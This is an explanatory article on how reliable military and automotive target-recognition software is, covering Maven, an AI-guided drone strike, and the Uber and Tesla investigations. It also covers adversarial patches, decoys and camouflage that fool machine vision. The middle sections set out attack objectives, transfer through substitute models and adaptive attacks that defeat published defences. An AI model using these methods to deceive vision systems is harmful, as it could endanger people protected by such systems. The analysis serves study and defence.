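The best-known accuracy figures compare Maven with people. The Kyiv Independent's summary of *NYT* reporting attributes them to Bloomberg. It says that soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, or 30% in snow. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets in real-world conflicts*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 60% and 84% but for "objects", and says that the human analysts worked with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The figures probably come from Manson, who told Hendrix that she saw a demonstration at the corps in about 2023 and then published a magazine article.

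Neither summary states whether the people and the software examined the same images, or how long the people had. "Correctly identify a tank" could mean the share of real tanks that Maven found or the share of its tank labels that were right. If it means the first, the comparison doesn't measure how often Maven mistook other objects for tanks. There is also no human figure for snow, so part of the drop to 30% may be because snow makes tanks harder for people to identify too.

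Manson's book also reports that models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. This drop would be expected if the models had learned to rely on the background, but jungle also hides people, and again there is no human score for comparison. The figures appeared in 2026, but the one for Afghanistan must describe software from 2021 or earlier, because American forces left that year.

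Maven's software has also changed too often for one percentage to describe it. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the software was not adapted to snow or tanks when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. American staff gathered new satellite images, had contractors retrain the models overnight, and used the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. In 2021 and 2022, the project cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

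The most informative figure in The Economist's review concerns false detections. Long after its introduction in Ukraine, Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. Suppose each square kilometre holds $d$ real targets, the software finds a share $r$ of them, and it makes $f$ false detections. The share of its detections that are correct is then

$$\frac{rd}{rd+f}$$

With $f=10$ and, for illustration, $r=0.6$, only about 6% of detections would be correct if there were one real target per square kilometre. For half of them to be correct, there would have to be about 17 targets per square kilometre. Targets might be that dense in a tank column on a road, but they rarely are in open countryside. People review Maven's detections before anyone acts on them, so a false detection mainly wastes an analyst's time, but in an autonomous weapon it could lead to a strike.

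The Pentagon has tried to run Maven's algorithms on drones. Manson said that developers adapted the algorithms for this purpose and trained them on large amounts of data about Chinese ships. The algorithms sometimes recognised a Chinese destroyer, but automatic target recognition on the drones has not succeeded. She attributed the failure partly to late software, bureaucratic infighting and the difficulty of fitting the algorithms to many kinds of drone. It is therefore weak evidence about how accurately the algorithms classify ships.

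### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Ukrainian officials and drone experts told the New York Times that people had programmed the drone to fly to that station (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). They said that once the drone was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. An analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington said that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

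In wreckage from this and other attacks on the city, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars each, but no antennas. Ukrainian officials said the computer from the petrol station attack was not encrypted, so they could see the terrain images that kept the drone on course and code that showed which kinds of target it could recognise. According to Meduza's summary of the *NYT* report (2026), the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.

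Of these findings, only the code bears directly on whether the drone selected its own target, and only the Ukrainian officials' description of it is public. Without an antenna, a drone cannot take orders by radio, but it could still fly to preset coordinates, as some older models do. The terrain images explain how the drone navigated. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other recovered drones were Jetson Orins. As Meduza points out, the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

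Even if the drone chose its own target, the deaths do not show that it misclassified anything. It hit a wall, and The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station. The software may have correctly recognised a propane tank and then steered badly, mistaken part of the building for a tank, or recognised nothing. To tell which happened, investigators would need the video from the last seconds of the flight and the labels and scores the software assigned. None of the three accounts mentions such records.

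Even with a perfect classifier, the drone could have killed people there, because its operators had sent it to a petrol station in a city with explosives on board. Local air defence officials say that Russia has aimed its autonomous drones at pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, which would mean that humans made the decision that put civilians in danger.

There is still reason to suspect that the software was unreliable. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that its developers had trained it in virtual reality. A model trained only on simulated scenes faces a distribution shift on any real street. That makes an error more plausible, but it is not evidence that one occurred on 6 July.

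A strike in Iran shows how easily people can blame the wrong part of a system. On 28 February 2026, a bomb hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. American investigators considered US forces likely responsible. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* notes that critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors in the campaign. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying one was a school* describes a Los Angeles Times investigation that traced the strike to failures in ageing target databases. Better image recognition alone would not have corrected those records.

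### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is much better documented. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had laser sensors (lidar), radar and cameras, and it recorded how its software labelled her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used this record to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

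| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
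| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's movement from its class and its earlier positions. It discarded those positions whenever the label changed, so it repeatedly treated the woman as a new object. It predicted that anything labelled "other" would stay where it was, and ignored such objects unless they were directly in the car's path. Classifying an object as unknown therefore made the car less cautious. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

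A correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label first changed to "bicycle", could have prevented the collision. The car was then about 48 metres away. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, it needed about 42 metres to stop, because the software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and increased it only gradually. By the time the software detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was little more than 20 metres away.

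The crash had other causes besides misclassification. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a crash, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

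Volvo's standard emergency braking was off while Uber's software was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's path and found that, with its system on, the car would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Afterwards, the company changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes. The NTSB's reconstruction shows in detail how the software failed once, but it cannot show how often the software mislabelled pedestrians whom the cars did not hit.

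### Tesla's check for poor visibility

A more recent US investigation concerns Tesla software that is supposed to detect when a car's camera images are degraded and warn the driver to take over. Tesla introduced the software when it began to phase out radar in mid-2021. Its driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies on cameras alone.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes it reviewed the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. The conditions of concern included glare and airborne obscurants,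 which would include dust and fog. Tesla's responses to the investigation revealed further crashes in which the software lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla started work on an improved check in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator, NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. It has also publicly claimed that a breakthrough in processing camera data removes the effect of glare. NHTSA said in March 2026 that it did not know when Tesla had deployed the improved check or which cars had it.

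NHTSA then opened a deeper investigation covering about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla a 24-part demand for information. The demand includes a request for an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA has stated concerns but has not yet made a final finding of a defect.

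Nine crashes among millions of cars are not enough to establish a failure rate. NHTSA believes it may be missing some crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data prevented the company from identifying every crash in which the system was active. The investigation also starts from crashes, so it cannot show how often the check worked and a driver took over in time.

### Why there are so few error rates

To calculate a useful error rate for a target classifier, an outsider would need to know how many objects of each kind were present, how many the software found, what else it labelled as a target, what the conditions were, and which version was running. None of the military figures reported here includes all of this. Bateman, who worked at the Pentagon when Maven began, complained in his interview with Manson that the US government will not disclose how well its main military AI systems work.

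Most of those who do release information have a stake in the impression it gives. Ukraine gains from portraying Russian weapons as reckless, and developers and programme staff gain from success stories. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. For example, Simpson disclosed a failure in his own service's programme, and Tesla conceded that its improved check might have made no difference in six of the nine crashes.

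A lack of reported errors doesn't show that these systems are accurate. In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine has tested drones that select their own targets, and Meduza notes that there have been no reports of deaths from those attacks. But if a drone destroys an empty truck by mistake, nobody dies, and the error may never become public.

Successes are just as hard to interpret. In one story from Manson's book, American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, the software detected him in less than a second. The Economist's review does not mention how many other videos the team tried, or how many people the software missed in them.

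## How do adversarial patterns change what a classifier reports, and can they be defended against?

Military classifiers had low accuracy in snow, in jungle and from a new viewing angle, although nobody had arranged those conditions to fool them. An opponent who can study a classifier may do more damage with an adversarial example.

### How an attacker finds a damaging change

Suppose a classifier $f$ correctly labels an image $x$ as class $y$. An attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

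$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, the number that developers try to reduce during training. It grows as the score of the correct class falls. The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker can make. In many laboratory studies, the attacker may change every colour value in the image, but none by more than a limit $\epsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, used a limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 0.3 for handwritten digits. Image files usually store 256 levels per colour, so 8/255 is a shift of at most eight levels, which most people would hardly notice. With an adversarial patch, the attacker can change pixels as much as they like, but only in a small part of the image.

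A linear classifier shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. As Wang, Pan and Wang explain, the most damaging change within the limit moves every input by the full $\epsilon$, up or down depending on the sign of its weight. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a total above zero means "military truck". A truck has a total of 2. If the attacker moves every pixel by 0.03 in the harmful direction, the total changes by

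$$-\epsilon\sum_{i}|w_i|=-0.03\times 10{,}000\times 0.01=-3$$

The total is now −1, so the label changes. If the total is the difference between the raw outputs for two classes, the softmax score for "military truck" drops from 0.88 to 0.27.

Random noise of the same size would raise the total about as often as lower it, and would typically change it by only 0.03. The optimised change has a hundred times as much effect because its 10,000 small effects all lower the total. With 100 pixels, the optimised change would lower the total by only 0.03. Neural networks are not linear, but over small changes they often behave close enough to linearly for this reasoning to apply.

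### Why secrecy protects a model only in part

A military developer would keep a network's internal values secret, but attacks designed on a substitute model can also work on the target. Gupta and Passerone describe attackers who train a substitute on whatever data they can get, and others who send images to the target system and learn from its answers. They also cite research in which images designed using CLIP models as substitutes made other large vision-language models give responses the attackers had chosen.

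Such transfer is possible partly because networks with similar training tend to rely on similar features. Wang, Pan and Wang cite research tracing the weakness to features that help predict a label but that a small change can alter.

The success rate of transfer varies widely. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) lists rates of 18.9%, 46.1% and 89.8% from three earlier studies of road signs. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied patches that hide cars from an overhead camera. They computed a patch on one detector and tried it on a version of the same detector that they had retrained on images of the local street. The retrained detector's average confidence in the cars fell from 0.96 to 0.36, below the usual detection threshold of 0.5. On a much smaller detector of a newer design, the patch lowered confidence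 only from 0.66 to 0.55.

Secrecy therefore makes attacks less reliable but does not rule them out. If a developer starts from a public pretrained network, opponents can use that network as a good substitute for the secret model when designing attacks. An opponent may also recover the model from a crashed weapon, especially if its computer is unencrypted, as officials said the one from Zaporizhzhia was.

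### From an image file to a printed pattern

In the field, an attacker cannot set pixels directly. They have to print a pattern and attach it to an object, and the camera then records it from some distance, at some angle and in some light. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and fine detail blurs at long range. The attacker therefore looks for a single pattern that works on average across many simulated conditions. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, express this aim in a form close to

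$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[c\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\big]+\lambda\,V(\delta)$$

where $A(x,\delta,t)$ is the image $x$ with the pattern $\delta$ added after a random change $t$ in size, angle or light, and $c$ is the detector's confidence that the object is there. $V$ is large for patterns with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters.

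Two experiments from 2018 made such attacks widely known. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. Their classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the frames. DARPA (2019), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, cited this type of failure to explain why it was funding defences. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface texture. A classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of photographs from different viewpoints and correctly identified it in 2%. Both teams had full access to the classifier they attacked, and neither classifier had to find the object in a larger scene.

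Detectors are generally harder to fool than classifiers, but Wang, Lau and colleagues fooled one with printed patches on car roofs. The patches cut an undefended detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01, so it missed the cars almost completely. Overhead cameras make the attack easier because little blocks their view of a roof and the viewing angle changes less than at street level.

Zheng and colleagues tested patches that hide people from a detector. They printed 30 types and took 540 pictures at various distances, angles and light levels. The detector's average precision for people rose from 60% at close range to 85% at nine metres, so the patches lost much of their effect with distance. The patches were also less effective in bright light. Nine metres is very close by military standards, although a larger pattern should work from farther away.

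### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested whether published attacks on road signs work against cars that people can buy. They tested four models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands popular in the United States. They used three published methods to make patches meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed the patches on two public detectors.

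This gave 30 combinations of car, sign, method and substitute detector, and the researchers ran each one three times. Two combinations worked every time, both hiding the stop sign from the same car model, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original studies had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%.

One reason may be that the cars remember signs. The researchers showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must work at every moment when the car could detect it, while a fake sign has to work only once. If there are $n$ such moments and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability $p$, then

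$$P(\text{hide})=p^{\,n},\qquad P(\text{fake})=1-(1-p)^{n}$$

With $p=0.9$ and $n=10$, hiding succeeds only 35% of the time, while faking almost always succeeds. These figures exaggerate the difference because successive video frames are not independent. But when the researchers took memory into account, some hiding attacks that had succeeded 50% to 90% of the time succeeded 6.6% of the time or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

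But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because every attack failed on the one car model that did not store stop signs in memory, and the model that missed stop signs in two combinations did store them. The researchers also tested in bright sunshine and at only 5 mph, which gave each car plenty of time to detect the sign. The same patches might work better against a faster car.

If a targeting system retained its detections in the same way, an opponent would struggle to hide a tank from it throughout an approach. But a single false detection could also keep a civilian vehicle on the target list until something removed it.

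### Training on attacked images

The standard defence, adversarial training, includes attacks in the training process. Developers look for network values $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

At each step of adversarial training, researchers compute changes to a batch of images that worsen the network's performance, then adjust the network to do better on the altered images. As the network improves, they compute new changes against it.

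Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can try every change, so testers usually run several strong attacks and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly after each one. The true robust accuracy may be lower, because a better attack could succeed where these failed. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that can change some images more than others, as long as the average change stays within a limit. In most of the paper's tests, it reduced accuracy more than the established attacks used for comparison.

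Training reduces a smooth loss because the error rate is hard to optimise directly, but a lower loss does not always mean fewer errors. Le and colleagues found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which, under attack, the network with the lower loss made more errors.

Classifiers are still much less accurate under attack than on unaltered images, even when the photographs are small. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that a network with 93.7% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 73.7% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. They predicted that larger models and more data would raise accuracy under attack only slowly, to a limit of about 90%. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show their original class. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, Liu, Dong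 and colleagues reported 59.6% accuracy under attack in 2023, with changes of up to 4/255.

Adversarial training can make a model less accurate on unaltered images. Wang, Lau and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20%, and a detector whose mean average precision fell by 36%. Adversarial training also needs a lot of data. When they tried it with the 780 training images from their street camera, training was unstable and the results were poor in every test.

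Their own defence, ARMOR, uses simpler changes to the training images. It blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so that the detector has to learn from the cars and not the background. It also pastes patches of random pixels onto the cars. A final stage adds ordinary images back, because a detector trained only on black backgrounds tends to report cars wherever the image isn't black. The table shows average detection confidence for cars with printed patches on their roofs. The attackers computed the patches without knowing about the defence.

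| Condition | Undefended | Retrained on local images | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Printed patch | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| No patch, motion blur | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Printed patch, motion blur | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

ARMOR kept average confidence above 0.5 in all four conditions, but it did much worse than the other detectors on blurred images without a patch. Confidence also varied a lot between cars, so ARMOR could still miss some of them.

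In a digital test, the detector retrained on local images gave cars with patches designed against it an average confidence of only 0.14, yet its average precision was 0.95. Average precision depends on whether cars score higher than other objects, not on whether they pass a fixed threshold. A buyer who looked only at average precision would think the patches had almost no effect, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector would miss most of the cars. A lower threshold would recover many of them on this one street but could produce many false detections in a busier place.

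### Guarantees against small changes and patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no permitted change can alter the label of a given image. The best-known method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each one and takes a vote among the classifier's labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that the winning label cannot change if the attacker's change is smaller than

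$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $p$, which must exceed 0.5, is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change barely shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The clouds around the original and the altered image mostly overlap, so the vote cannot differ much. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.99$, the guarantee covers any change smaller than 0.58.

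Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a similar method in 2022, with a second model that removes the noise before classification. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against changes of size 0.5 or less, which is a very small limit. A typical ImageNet classifier takes about 150,000 colour values, so a change of size 0.5 spread evenly would move each value by a third of one brightness level. An attack that moves every value by 4/255 has a size of about 6, twelve times the certified limit.

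Smoothing is also slow, because it may need thousands of classifications per frame, and it does not suit patches, which change a few pixels a lot. In tests by Wang, Lau and colleagues, a smoothed detector's average confidence dropped from 0.91 to 0.46 when the cars carried patches of random, unoptimised pixels.

Other methods certify against patches directly. PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, covers one part of the image after another and classifies what remains. At least one cover hides the whole patch. If the classifier gives the right label under every pair of covers, no patch of the permitted size can change the final answer.

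| Images | Permitted change | Accuracy under attack | Type of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 73.7% | strong attacks | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 59.6% | strong attacks | Liu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | total size 0.5 | 71% | certificate | Carlini and colleagues |
| ImageNet | one square patch, 2% of pixels | 62.1% | certificate | Xiang and colleagues |

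These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because each is based on different assumptions about the attacker. None would apply to an attacker who covered a truck's whole roof with a pattern, because the pattern would fill far more than 2% of a close-up image of the truck.

Certification is harder for detectors, which have to find an unknown number of objects. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified methods, ObjectSeeker and DetectorGuard, against a single patch. Average precision for detecting people was about 69 with either method, compared with 32 for the undefended detector and 87 for NutNet, the best defence without a guarantee. However, the attack was not designed to evade NutNet, while a certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. But the certified methods assume limits on the number and size of patches, which an attacker may exceed, and the computation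 ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

### Why published defences keep failing

Many defences looked strong only because their developers tested them against attacks that weren't designed to get around them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the loss hard for an attacker to optimise. With modified attacks, they broke six of the seven completely and one partially. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, most of which had already been tested against supposedly adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the specific defence.

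Zheng and colleagues found the same result among defences that look for a patch and erase it. LGS searches for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it with a smoother pattern. SAC uses a network trained to locate patches, and adaptive attacks bypassed it easily. PAD, which compares regions of the image using a large segmentation model, resisted attacks much better.

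The researchers attribute PAD's resistance partly to how hard it is to calculate an attack through such a complex model. The 2018 results are a reason for caution, because later attackers overcame that kind of difficulty. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, and in the tests with printed patches it sometimes mistook people for patches and erased them. A weapon with this fault could fail to detect civilians near a target.

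Patch-finding defences are also vulnerable to distribution shift because they learn from examples of patches. Retraining SAC on a collection with many more types of patch raised average precision for detecting people from 4 to 71 under one unfamiliar type. Another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18 to 22 against the same patches. A broad collection can help a lot, but developers cannot tell in advance how well a defence will handle a pattern missing from its training examples.

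ARMOR's developers tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. Their first attack, in digital images, lowered average confidence to 0.62, compared with 0.30 or less for the other defences. They then tried several variations, and simply starting the search from a random pattern lowered average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual detection threshold. Other teams may well find stronger attacks.

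### What DARPA has learned

DARPA has run two programmes on this problem. The first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), began because existing defences worked only against particular attacks. According to DARPA's *GARD*, the programme aimed to develop a theory of these weaknesses and to build defences against broad categories of attack. Its researchers released a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox and a set of photographs of printed patches.

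The programme was due to finish in 2024. That March, a DARPA official said GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The official gave no robust accuracy figures. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, had been more cautious the year before in an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He did not expect any single defence to work forever and said practice was ahead of theory. Encryption experts can calculate how much security a longer key provides, but Draper said AI had no equivalent measure.

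The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), tests whether attacks work on real military systems. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the risk to battlefield systems remains "largely unknown".

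SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the enemy. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that the team planned to attack driverless ground vehicles first and then drones. The programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told the magazine that research had focused too much on the model, when an enemy could also interfere with sensors, data links or the surroundings. An attacker who can corrupt the video feed may not need an adversarial pattern.

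DARPA has published no SABER results as of December 2026, and some of the work has only recently begun. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work could continue into 2028.

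## Do decoys, paint and disguises fool machine vision?

An opponent can also try to mislead a classifier without any computation, with the paint, nets and dummy weapons that armies have long used against people. In 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine seem to have begun using some of these against drones with target-recognition software. Laboratories have measured how optimised patches affect detectors, but most of the public evidence on paint and decoys is photographs and the opinions of soldiers, bloggers and experts.

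### Three kinds of deception and their victims

Soldiers who disguise a truck hope a drone will miss it, which would be a false negative. If the disguise works, the side that sent the drone is harmed, because its troops will later face the ammunition the truck delivers.

A dummy tank is meant to cause a false positive. If it does, the attacker wastes a weapon on it and may overlook the real tank nearby. The strike may also kill people near the dummy, so it matters where an army puts its decoys.

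An opponent could also make a protected person or object look like a target. The broadcaster RFE/RL notes that forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of Russia's invasion, would be obvious cues for software meant to detect Russian vehicles. Someone could paint a Z on a civilian truck to provoke a strike and then blame the other side. This would also be a false positive, but with civilian victims. Reports on the paint and decoys of 2026 describe no deliberate case of this. Developers can cause the same error by accident when they retrain a classifier to recognise a disguise.

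### Trucks with zebra stripes

In late May 2026, pro-Russian bloggers began posting photographs of military trucks painted with contrasting stripes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified two makes of truck and at least two patterns, one with fairly straight stripes and one with swirling, leaf-like shapes. The paint covered most of each truck, including the wheels. It resembled the "dazzle" camouflage that the British navy put on ships in the First World War to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's course and speed. One blogger said the stripes were meant to confuse the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses to attack supply vehicles far behind the front.

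There is good reason to think the stripes could work. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that they push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer looks like the images the classifier learned from. The painters have deliberately caused a covariate shift.

In 2023, Russia laid tyres on the wings of its bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said the following year that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above if it has tyres on its wings. Her remark is the best evidence that a crude disguise can affect such models, but it included no figures and does not show that any missile missed a bomber.

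The evidence that the stripes fail is just as thin. According to Charter97 (2026), the pro-war Russian channel Two Majors tested the AI systems Perplexity, Gemini and Grok, and all three recognised the truck and noticed the camouflage. The channel had no obvious reason to belittle its own side's camouflage. But a cheap drone can't run models of that size on board, and its camera may show the truck as a small, blurred shape. UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) quotes Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, as saying the paint will not prevent strikes in any way. He gave no data either, and a pilot who steers by eye could hit a striped truck even if software failed to recognise it.

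Many experts doubt that paint can deceive a thermal camera, which records heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, said that stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on heat (*Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, Modern Ghana, 2026, reprinted from France 24). Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones* cites a stronger claim by the Ukrainian news site Defense Express, that the pattern would not affect thermal sensors at all. In sunshine, however, black paint gets hotter than white paint, so the stripes could appear in the thermal image too. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said in the France 24 article that whether the stripes work also depends on how a drone combines its cameras and whether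 the paint reduces the truck's heat signature.

The stripes can help only if software searches for the truck before a person looks. Newdick points out that people can spot a striped truck far more easily than a plain green one. In July, human operators were still flying battlefield drones remotely, according to the Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026). Brave1, a Ukrainian defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. But the Hornet reportedly lets an operator choose from objects that its software may have flagged. If one person oversees several drones this way, a truck that the software doesn't flag could escape because nobody is watching that drone's camera.

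Comparing losses of striped and plain trucks on the same roads would measure the effect. If drones destroy 10% of plain trucks in a month and stripes halve that rate, the comparison would need about 430 trucks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ukraine could get an answer sooner by running a drone's detector on a captured truck before and after striping it, but neither side has published such a test.

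### Mannequins, dummy weapons and unarmed drones

In November 2026, a Telegram channel published footage of mannequins in military gear beside roads in Russian-occupied territory. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) explains that the mannequins imitate the small teams that shoot down drones. The channel's analysts thought Russia was probably trying to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. Militarnyi reports no case in which a drone attacked a mannequin or ignored real soldiers because of one.

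Ukraine's 42nd Brigade filmed a dummy of the Russian Kozerog launcher, according to Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*. The brigade's spokesperson said Russian crews often fire from a hidden position close to such a dummy. Ukrainian drone operators searching for the source of the fire may then find the dummy first. In another case, Russian soldiers disguised a damaged tank as the one that had fired, while the working tank stood in a better-hidden shelter nearby.

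Both tricks target human operators, so they are weak evidence about classifiers. The brigade must also have seen through both, since it described them. A decoy that works may never become public, because the people it deceives believe they hit a real weapon. Published examples therefore can't show how often decoys succeed.

Russia has also spent about €110 million on importing full-size inflatable models of aircraft, tanks, air defence systems and artillery, mostly from China, according to customs data reported in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026). Brüggmann writes that the models can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. The customs data are good evidence of the purchases, but they cannot show how a drone's software labels the decoys.

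The evidence is strongest for unarmed drones. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes two Russian models, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source. On radar, the drone looks enough like an armed Shahed for defenders to treat it as a threat. Maurin cites media reports that such decoys made up half of the drones in some Russian attacks. Each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

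These decoys can use up a defender's missiles even if the crew knows about them. If half of the incoming drones are decoys and they all look the same on radar, each has a 0.5 chance of being armed. Under the rule given earlier, the crew should still fire whenever letting an armed drone through would be worse than wasting a missile, as it would be if the target were a power station. Cheaper interceptors make a wasted shot a smaller loss. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500, which may be less than the price of the decoy it destroys.

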